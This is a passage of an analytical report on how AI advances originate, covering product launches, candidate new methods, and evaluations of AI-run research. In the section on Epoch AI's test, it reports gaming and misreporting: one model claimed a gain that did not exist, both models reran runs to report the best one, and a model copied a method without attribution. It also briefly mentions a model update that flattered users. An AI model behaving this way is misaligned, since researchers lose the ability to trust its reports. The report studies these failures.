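| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | o1's RL | OpenAI, September 2024 | 11 months | Packaged | Already matched (xAI's Grok 4) |

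Only o1-preview clearly introduced a new paradigm, and five of the seven launches after it used the same kind of RL. Hassabis would expect this pattern, in which a new method appears and companies then spend a year or two developing it. But the choice of years favours his view, because seven of the nine launches fall within the eleven months after o1-preview, when its influence was bound to be strong.

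The median lag between research and launch is eight or nine months, but it depends on which research is taken as the starting point. For example, the lag for o1-preview is zero here but would be 32 months if counted from chain-of-thought prompting, which dates from January 2022.

AlphaEvolve shows how much an extension of a known method can achieve. It builds on FunSearch, which worked on short functions, by using stronger models to rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969. It also improved the scheduling in Google's data centres enough to recover 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Like RL on checked answers, the method needs an automatic way to score results.

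The olympiad systems are harder to classify. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level with systems that wrote proofs in a formal language, after people had translated the problems for them. A year later, its new system and OpenAI's both worked in ordinary language, and each solved five of the six problems. Pachocki confirmed in OpenAI's *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025) that the company's model had used no tools. The two companies announced their results two days apart, but both had waited for the same contest, so the gap doesn't measure how long either took to catch up.

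Of the launches traced here, GPT-5 had one of the simplest origins, despite being described in the grandest terms. OpenAI told business customers that it "brings together all of our research breakthroughs". It consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, the fast model replaced GPT-4o and the reasoning model replaced o3. In a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an interview with Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, the company's stated aim was to bring reasoning "into the mainstream", so that users no longer had to pick a mode.

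On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 2.9 points more than o3, which OpenAI had released 16 weeks earlier. The trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, or 4.3 points in 16 weeks. The 1.4-point shortfall is too small to mean much, but GPT-5 was certainly not a large jump in capability. Its clearest technical gain was in efficiency. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens.

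### How OpenAI trained deep research

OpenAI's deep research is a research-led product, meaning one launched mainly to bring a new research result to users. It answers a user's question with a cited report in 5 to 30 minutes. Google had launched a product with the same name and purpose two months earlier, but OpenAI used a different kind of training.

Isa Fulford, who helped start the project, says it began about a year before the launch. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, she recalls the new reasoning models doing well internally on mathematics and science. She and her colleague Yash Patil thought the same training could work for longer tasks in which a model has to act. They chose online research because so many people do it for a living, and built a demonstration.

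Developers usually built such agents as flowcharts. A programmer set the steps in advance, such as generating search terms, reading the top results and summarising them, and a language model carried out each step. Josh Tobin, who led the product with Fulford, had built agents this way at a start-up. He found that they made good prototypes but soon broke down in real use, because nobody can foresee every situation. The model also makes poor decisions within the steps, because its developers never trained it for those decisions.

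OpenAI instead took an early version of o3, gave it a browser and a tool for running Python code, and trained it on whole tasks. The model reasons, searches, reads the results and chooses what to look for next until it writes an answer. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes some tasks with a known correct answer and more open-ended ones with a rubric. A reasoning model graded the responses to both. The reward therefore covered the whole search, including any change of plan, and the model learned strategies that nobody had written down.

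Tobin draws the same lesson as Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but he also names high-quality training data as one of the less obvious reasons for success. The team collected the browsing tasks specially. The product therefore combined an existing method with much new data, which makes it optimisation within the paradigm o1 introduced.

### What the launch scores showed

The most quoted result from the launch of OpenAI's deep research was its score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) lists scores of 9.1% for o1 and 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1, but deep research could browse the web and run code, and the other models could not. A commenter in *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, on the forum LessWrong, thought this might explain most of the difference. Another replied that the training was meant to teach the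 model to use tools, so testing it without them would miss the point. Both are right, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the browser.

GAIA, a test of practical questions that take several steps, gives a fairer comparison because earlier entrants also used tools. Deep research scored 67.4% and the previous best system 63.6%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised deep research's score to 72.6%, using 64 times the compute. Deep research did improve on earlier systems, but by much less than the headline suggested. OpenAI also found that the test's answers had leaked widely online and had to block several websites.

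### The open copies

The day after the launch, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave itself 24 hours to reproduce the product. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports 55.2% on GAIA, compared with about 46% for the previous best open system. Most of the gain came from letting the model write its actions as short programs. The same setup scored 33% when the model had to write them in JSON, a rigid data format.

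Hugging Face copied the software around the model within a day, but its agent ran on OpenAI's o1, so the expensive part still came from OpenAI. The team did no RL on browsing. The remaining gap of 12 points is a rough upper limit on what OpenAI's RL on browsing added, because deep research also had a stronger underlying model and a better browser.

Copying the training took longer. Alibaba published its full recipe in October 2025, in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*. The company started from a small Qwen3 base model that uses 3.3 billion parameters for each token and continued pretraining it on examples of agents at work. It then trained the model to imitate good searches, and finished with RL. Other models generated the training questions, which avoided the cost of human experts. Practising on the live web is slow, expensive and unstable, so the team tested its methods in a simulated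 web first.

The *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which presents a later agent, collects scores for most of these systems. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online:

| System | Underlying model | Humanity's Last Exam | GAIA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, February 2025 | Early o3 | 26.6% | 67.4% | 51.5% |
| Hugging Face's copy, February 2025 | o1 | – | 55.2% | – |
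| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | o3 | 20.2% | 70.5% | 49.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, October 2025 | Qwen3 | 32.9% | 70.9% | 43.4% |
| Yunque DeepResearch, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 51.7% | 78.6% | 62.5% |

The developers reported these scores themselves and did not all test under the same conditions, so small differences mean little. Alibaba's small model scored higher than OpenAI's product on two tests and clearly lower on BrowseComp.

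The comparison with general models is more telling, because special training gave OpenAI a lead for only some months before ordinary models learned the same skill. Two months after deep research launched, the released version of o3 came within two points of it on BrowseComp. Yunque's designers report that their framework raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same test by 10 points, compared with running the model in a simple loop of thinking and acting. The model therefore scored about 52.5% in the simple loop, slightly above deep research's score a year earlier.

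### Why ChatGPT surprised its makers

Unlike deep research, which gave people something they could not previously get from OpenAI, ChatGPT offered almost nothing that its developers considered new. In OpenAI's podcast *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), the host, Andrew Mayne, recalls that ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5, had been out for months and that the test scores were about the same. OpenAI had added a chat window and reduced the need for careful prompting. The company planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5" until shortly before the launch.

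*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven's oral history for MIT Technology Review, reports that people inside OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of two-year-old technology. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists, said they did not want to oversell it as a fundamental advance. They wanted public feedback to help them fix its flaws.

Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on internally. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes. The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions, and Chen recalls that only about five of the answers were acceptable.

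Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison quotes, but a million people used it within five days. On the first day, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, thought the dashboard was broken, and on the third he expected the excitement to fade. Weeks later, at the Christmas party, the chief executive, Sam Altman, still predicted that it would fade. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

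Chen's explanation is that people who build models quickly get used to them and lose sight of how they look to a newcomer. This is plausible, and the team only later recognised early testers' heavy use of the chatbot as a sign of staying power. According to a history by The Verge, reproduced in TechYes (2024), Fedus remembered about 10% of a small group of testers using it every day. Two of them, both company founders, kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day.

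Google, too, had already built chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, though *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, TwinMind's summary of an interview with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, describes them as more suited to playing characters than to practical work. KubeDojo's *The Product Shock* dates the announcement of Bard, Google's response to ChatGPT, to 6 February 2023 and Microsoft's announcement of a new Bing to the next day. Bing ran on OpenAI's technology, so its launch doesn't show that a rival had caught up.

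ChatGPT mattered little for forecasting capability, since the model's scores had hardly changed, but it was the most important launch in the sample for forecasting use, investment or public attention. Usage also affected later research. Chen says that user feedback became one of the main ways OpenAI improves its models, though training on approval can make a model flatter people, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

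### How OpenAI divides its effort

If launches mostly package earlier research, future launches depend on how much research a company does without a product in mind. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025), Chen said the research division had about 500 people and 300 projects. Pachocki sets the long-term direction, and every month or two he and Chen rank the projects and allocate computing power accordingly. Chen says the hardest decisions are the ones to say no.

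Chen also said that exploratory research uses more compute than training the models the company releases. This agrees with the public estimates of experimental spending that Patel cited to Sutskever. But Chen did not define exploratory research, which could include anything from a search for new paradigms to hundreds of small runs that tune the next model. He was also speaking as a recruiter, in an interview that began with Meta's attempts to hire his staff, and researchers like to hear that a company puts research first.

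His account of the reasoning project is better evidence that the policy is real. He said OpenAI had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, when pretraining and ordinary post-training were working well and few people saw a need for anything else. In his view, an incremental update puts a company ahead for weeks or months, while a company that finds a new paradigm also gets to shape what follows. The launch table only partly supports him. OpenAI made four of the products that used o1's RL, counting its olympiad system, but rivals had their own reasoning models within months.

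Chen refuses to rank research above engineering, because so much of building a large model is making small percentage gains in speed and numerical accuracy. Debugging shows how the two mix. According to Pachocki and Chen's interview with a16z, bugs can sit in the software for months and invalidate experiments unnoticed, so finding one can be a breakthrough in itself. An outsider would see a sudden advance and might well look for a new idea behind it.

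### Two simple rules for predicting who comes next

A forecaster might expect the next advance to come from whoever made the last one, or from whoever published the idea behind it. Each rule can be scored on the eight launches after ChatGPT, with one point for a correct prediction, or half a point if two companies share the launch. No one had published o1's method before o1-preview, so the second rule is applied to the method's best-known published ingredient, chain-of-thought prompting, which came from Google.

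| Launch | Maker | Made the last one | Published the idea | Always guess OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google's Deep Research | Google | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's deep research | OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaEvolve | Google DeepMind | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Olympiad systems | Both | ½ | ½ | ½ |
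| GPT-5 | OpenAI | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 8** | | **2** | **4½** | **4½** |

The company behind the last launch is a poor predictor of who will launch the next product, because the lead kept moving between companies. Predicting that whoever published the idea will launch the product works better, but no better than guessing OpenAI every time. Guessing OpenAI does well partly because the sample contains so many OpenAI launches.

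Small changes in the scoring also matter. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. Ordering the launches by announcement date raises the first rule's score from 2 to 3. If o3, GPT-5 and OpenAI's deep research are all traced back to chain-of-thought prompting, the second rule's score falls from 4½ to 1½. A rule that depends this much on how far back one traces an idea is of little use for prediction, because nobody knows in advance which of many published ideas will lead to a launch.

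The table does support a weaker rule, that major launches come from companies with a strong base model of their own. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made all nine launches, and each had such a model. Princeton published a working coding agent ten months before Claude Code but could not train a frontier model to go with it. The sample exaggerates this pattern too, since launches by famous companies get more attention.

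### What launch histories leave out

Lags measured from publication dates leave out most of the work. The table shows OpenAI's deep research launching five months after o1-preview, but Fulford's project began about a year before that launch, when o1 was still secret. A competitor relying on public information would have started at least half a year later. The table also gives o1-preview a lag of zero, although years of research preceded it.

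Outsiders hear about only a handful of the 300 projects on Chen's list, usually the ones that worked. The launches therefore show where successful ideas came from but not how often ideas succeed, which a forecaster needs to know to judge how likely the next project is to work.

Companies also choose how to label their launches. OpenAI called ChatGPT a low-key research preview and deep research "a new agentic capability", although Google already sold something similar to deep research. Neither label was a good guide to how much had changed. Version numbers are just as unreliable, because a company can give the next whole number to any model.

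### Whether the record foretold 2026

At the end of 2025, a forecaster with this table would have expected more RL on reasoning, more agents and better mathematics. The olympiad systems suggested that mathematics would improve, and in September Pachocki and Chen had named actual discovery as the next milestone. They estimated that their models could reason usefully for roughly one to five hours and were working to extend that. By late 2026, OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking mathematics. The forecast would have been right about the direction, but the forecaster could not have told from the table how far the models would get in a year.

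Coding agents were also a visible trend, but they became useful suddenly. Anthropic had launched Claude Code, which lets a model read, edit and run the files in a software project, in February 2025. Many programmers date the change to that November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Willison (2026) collects their reactions in *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*. Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, a writer who once ran a software firm, called it a great surprise.

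No new paradigm explains the change, at least publicly. One of the November models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could work beyond its normal memory limit by pruning its own history, but Willison notes that Claude Code already did something similar. Scores also rose without a sudden jump on SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of repairs to real software. GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August, and in November Codex-Max scored 77.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 81%. Willison's explanation is that the models improved gradually until they crossed an invisible line and could solve much harder problems. If so, a launch date is a bad predictor of when a product starts to matter, as with Claude Code, which needed nine months of better models.

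A forecaster relying on the table would have been most clearly wrong about pretraining. None of the nine launches depended on a new pretraining advance, and adding GPT-4.5 to the sample would only have strengthened the belief that progress in pretraining was over. Yet OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026. Chen had hinted at this on 1 December 2025, when he told Core Memory that the company had spent half a year rebuilding its pretraining effort and could now compete with Google's Gemini 3. To predict the improvement, a forecaster would have had to trust an executive who needed to respond to a rival's successful launch, despite two years of products that suggested otherwise.

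A forecaster who always guessed OpenAI, or who picked the company behind the last launch, would have predicted that OpenAI would lead in 2026. But in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch's index.

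## Judging the candidates for the next new method

Launch histories record only the ideas that reached a product. A forecaster can also look at ideas that researchers are still developing and ask how far each has got. The histories of the transformer and of reasoning models suggest five questions:

1. Which limit of present models does the method address, and is ordinary scaling already removing that limit?
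2. What is its best result against a well-tuned current method?
3. What is the largest amount of compute at which anyone has tested it?
4. Does its advantage grow with compute?
5. Who could afford to scale it?

A recent price helps answer the last question. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it spent about $4 million on a training run of roughly 10^24 FLOP. At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $400 million. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that.

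The checklist can miss good ideas. RL on checked answers would have failed the second question when DeepSeek first tried it on small general models, and before September 2024 outsiders had no o1 results to examine.

### Learning after deployment

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its developer releases it. A user can explain a company's procedures to the model, and it will follow them for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. Continual learning would let the model keep what it has learned. Simply training the model on each new thing as it comes up tends to overwrite older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

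In June 2025, researchers at MIT presented SEAL, in which a model writes its own study notes on a passage and then trains on them. After RL improved its notes, the model answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly without rereading them, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But it forgot earlier passages as it studied later ones. In November, Google researchers presented Hope, a network in which some parts update quickly to hold recent information and others change slowly. A version with 1.3 billion parameters scored about five points higher than a transformer of the same size, averaged across common language tests.

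OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, doubts that continual learning is a separate problem. In *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (April 2026), he said he was "a little confused" by the new laboratories forming around it. He agreed that continual learning is the goal, but said that GPT models had been interesting since GPT-3 because they learn from their context (the text in front of them). In his view, pretraining gives models this ability and RL improves it. He added that learning in context needs even less data than RL on a specific task. Asked whether more pretraining and RL was the best path, he said it had brought the most progress so far, and that there were certainly more ideas to try.

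People who work on continual learning had already given their main answer. Hope's designers compare a language model to a patient with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but cannot form new long-term memories. What the model learns in context is lost once the context is gone. Patel makes a similar objection, imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next. He argues that no set of instructions would produce a good player.

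Longer contexts weaken this objection but don't remove it. An assistant that reads and writes 40,000 tokens a day would accumulate about 44 million tokens in three years. Magic announced a model with a 100-million-token context window in 2024, so the whole record could in principle fit. The model would still have to find and combine the relevant parts, and the user would pay for the long context with every answer.

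Some recent methods combine the two approaches. In self-distillation, a model that can see a correction or a worked example in its context teaches a copy of itself that can't. Training then moves what the model learned from its context into its parameters. If developers could run this safely for months on a released model, it would count as a new paradigm by this report's definition, because it would give them a new place to use compute. Better use of long contexts would not count, because pretraining and RL already deliver it. Pachocki's doubt is therefore directly relevant to the first question, because scaling may remove much of the limit before a separate method is ready.

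### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. A robot with one can compare several movements before trying any. LeCun, who doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI, left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models. The company raised about a billion dollars in early 2026.

His approach hides part of a video and trains a network to predict a summary of the missing part. Because the network doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which his group released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then plan movements for arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and succeeded in 65% to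 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and move it.

The rival approach generates the world in full. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk through. It runs at 24 frames a second and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, produces three-dimensional scenes that stay fixed. DeepMind wants to train agents in Genie's worlds, which would make world models a source of practice for RL. LeCun wants world models to replace language models at the centre of the system.

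Language models have learned about the physical world mostly from descriptions and pictures, which does limit them. But video and robot-arm results don't show whether a world model would help with reasoning, programming or research, where the recent gains under debate occurred. A successful world model might transform robotics without changing the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Learning mainly from experience

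In an April 2025 essay, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued that human data is running out as a source of progress. They want agents that act continuously for months or years and learn from the measurable consequences. A health assistant might learn from a person's resting heart rate, for example, and a tutor from exam results. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which also raised about a billion dollars in 2026.

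The leading example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, part of DeepMind's silver-medal system at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. But it was also built around a pretrained language model, so it is better evidence for adding experience to human data than for doing without human data.

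A second, more unusual result is a learning rule discovered by a computer, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published in October 2025. Their system had many agents play video games and adjusted the agents' learning rule, keeping changes that made them learn better. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked on games that weren't used to discover it. Rules discovered using a more varied set of games performed better, which is encouraging for scaling. However, games run quickly and provide a score, whereas it takes weeks to find out whether a health assistant's advice helped.

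Reasoning models already learn from experience in a limited sense, since RL trains them on their own scored attempts. Longer tasks and better graders extend that paradigm. Silver and Sutton's proposal would be a new paradigm if agents learned continuously from the real consequences of their actions, though it would then largely coincide with continual learning. It would also be new if agents did well without pretraining on human text, but nobody has publicly shown this outside games and similar closed problems.

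### New architectures and memory designs

Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot (October 2025), replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with a mechanism that uses less computation by keeping a running summary of fixed size. For contexts of a million tokens, it needs up to 75% less memory for stored context and produces text up to six times as fast. Its gain in training efficiency was only about 1.16×, so it mainly saves memory and time when the model is used.

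DeepSeek's Engram (January 2026) adds a large table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens, much like the hints in the NanoGPT speedrun. DeepSeek tested it on a model with 27 billion parameters, most of them unused for any one token. At equal size and compute, the model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on a test of general knowledge and 5.0 points higher on a set of hard reasoning tasks. DeepSeek says the table helps because the early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases. The gain in reasoning is mild evidence that lookup can help a large model do more than reproduce stock phrases.

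Magic's result comes from a much larger test. The company says its pretraining recipe needs over ten times less compute than those of the leading open models. It measured loss per byte of text, which removes the tokenizer problem, on three kinds of material that its models had not seen. The table gives the compute-efficiency gain over each rival:

| Rival base model | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics |
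|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29× | 24× | 72× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Kimi K2 | 31× | 41× | 58× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× |

The gain over DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro, is greater than the gain over Flash in every column. A scale-dependent method would produce this pattern, but two models are weak evidence. The gains in mathematics range from 15× to 127×, which suggests that the choice of training data matters a great deal, since a better algorithm alone should give about the same gain over every competing model.

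Loss on private code fell by 0.020 between Magic's 10^22 and 10^23 runs, but by only 0.008 between its 10^23 and 10^24 runs. On the other two kinds of text, the improvement also shrank by more than half. The run labels are rounded and the last step may have been somewhat shorter than tenfold, which could explain part of this slowdown. If the rest is real, Magic's advantage may shrink at frontier budgets. Magic describes its recipe as many gains compounded, so it looks like optimisation unless one of its parts makes the scaling curve steeper.

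The next table applies the third, fourth and fifth questions to one or two leading results for each candidate. The FLOP figures for Hope and Engram assume six FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Candidate | Largest test | Cost at Magic's price | Does the advantage grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (Hope) | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | about $3,000 | Too few sizes to tell |
| World models (V-JEPA 2) | 1 billion parameters, a million hours of video | Not comparable | Scores rise with size; no comparison with language models |
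| Experience (the discovered rule) | About 100 simulated environments | Not comparable | More variety gives a better rule |
| Memory (Engram) | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | about $24,000 | Promising, but far from frontier budgets |
| Pretraining recipe (Magic) | 10^24 FLOP | $4 million | Mixed signs |

The largest test of Hope used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Many groups could afford to repeat it at a hundred times the scale, for about $300,000, and the result would be more informative than further argument about whether continual learning is a separate problem. A start-up with a billion dollars could pay for only one or two frontier runs of 10^26 FLOP, even if it spent the money on nothing else. LeCun's or Silver's company could therefore demonstrate a new method but would struggle to stay ahead once a larger rival adopted it.

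### Epoch AI's test of AI-run research

AI itself may also find new methods. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the design. The testers chose a recent post-training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, a strong older method to start from and 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access. Each model had to think of a new technique, write the code, run experiments and decide when to stop. The testers then measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the older method each model achieved.

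GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. The model also seems to have copied the technique from methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, despite the model's claim that it did.

Both models had also repeated nearly identical runs and reported the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show that they knew reporting the best run would inflate the result, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye point out that if an AI researcher behaves this way, people would have to check everything it reports, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

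The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without attribution, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Even with the right idea, both models had trouble making it work.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and most human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method would also fail to match it. A fairer comparison would give the same budget to several human researchers who didn't already know the method. The test has also used only one target method so far. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a strong new method on request, but weaker evidence about how far they are from an ordinary researcher.

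### What OpenAI and METR measured

Figures from inside the companies show more progress, because they cover a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
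|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also depend on the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rates can change when people delegate harder or easier work. Each task is also only one piece of a project. If five tasks in a row each have a 46% chance of success, and the chances are independent, an agent completes all five about 2% of the time. A person who steps in after each failure avoids that problem, so agents can be very useful to researchers long before they can replace them.

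Two months earlier, in a post with the same main title, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably increase more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

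The Decoder reports one example of such work, in which GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports that Anthropic said in June that Claude can handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts. In this report's terms, Anthropic was claiming that AI can do much of the optimisation, and it left new paradigms to people.

METR tried to measure the effect on Anthropic's models. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses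 that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast. This estimate is very uncertain. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic scaled up RL a year after OpenAI, would also reduce AI's share. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

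METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there. So the assessment fits Epoch's test better than the headlines suggest. Models can double the pace of a research programme by speeding up its coding, debugging and tuning, while people supply most of the new methods.

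### Why theorems came before training methods

AI's failure to invent a training method looks odd beside its record in mathematics. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that the Lean community confirmed the proof, which runs to some 17 million lines. A general inability to find new ideas therefore doesn't explain what holds models back in AI research.

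Part of the difference comes from how each field tests ideas. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and a correct proof stays correct. Experiments on a training method give noisy scores, and the method may help one model but harm another, or work very differently at large scale than at small scale. RL can therefore give a model enormous practice at proofs but much less at inventing training methods. DeepMind's discovered learning rule is consistent with this. A machine found that new training method through a search designed by people, in which each trial took little compute and had a clear score.

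OpenAI expects the difference to narrow. Pachocki wrote in November that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. Several observations support him. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. The company's groundbreaking mathematics came with these lower losses. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has helped find insights about pretraining, and that the company's success rate on research tasks has doubled. Pachocki also said in April that skill in mathematical reasoning carries over to AI research, and that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians.

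Pretraining is also a better target for AI than most research, because its result is a single number that a program can calculate. This makes it more like mathematics than like deciding what makes a chatbot helpful.

Still, there is little public evidence that models produce new ideas. In April, Pachocki said that internal models had contributed some minor but impactful ideas, very small compared with what he expected later. He did not expect any system in 2026 to manage an instruction as broad as improving a model's capabilities. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, so an avalanche of advances in 2027 would have to come from people working with AI, or from an automated researcher arriving early. He also said only that the avalanche could "conceivably" happen, in an essay that argues for common limits on AI development. He was describing a possibility that he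 wants companies to prepare for, not making a forecast.

### Whether experiments hold research back

The main argument against an avalanche is that ideas have to be tested, and tests take compute. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up a share w of a project's time, and that AI makes everything else s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Rest 3× faster | Rest 10× faster | Rest takes no time |
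|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9× | 2.7× | 3.3× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 70% | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.4× |

If researchers spend half their time waiting, doing the rest of their work instantly would only double their pace. METR's estimates imply a 1.6× speed-up, which would be impossible if waiting took more than about 62% of the time.

The formula treats the experiments as fixed, but AI can improve those too. An agent that spots a failing run early frees the chips for other work, and OpenAI's agents are best at monitoring. More efficient training also allows more experiments on the same computers. Speaking personally, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large component of the recent acceleration (quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase*). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that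 would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

New methods are harder to judge when their benefits appear only at scale, because small experiments can't show their full value. The 3,000 GPU-hours in Epoch's test amount to between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on current chips, at most a ten-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run. An AI researcher limited to that much compute might reject the next transformer or underestimate its value.

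Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines what this means for the idea that AI could improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. He accepts that scale-dependent methods count against the idea, but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. A company that compares this quarter's recipe with last quarter's at today's budget uses the transformer in both, so the comparison excludes the transformer's growing advantage over older designs and mostly measures progress that doesn't depend on a larger budget.

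This answers the objection for a company's own recent measurements, if Davidson has guessed correctly how companies make them. It doesn't answer it for forecasts that rely on the long historical record, where Gundlach and colleagues found that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, or for a method that needs a budget nobody has yet tried. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the matter, which only they can currently see.

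## Putting odds on when and where the next advance comes

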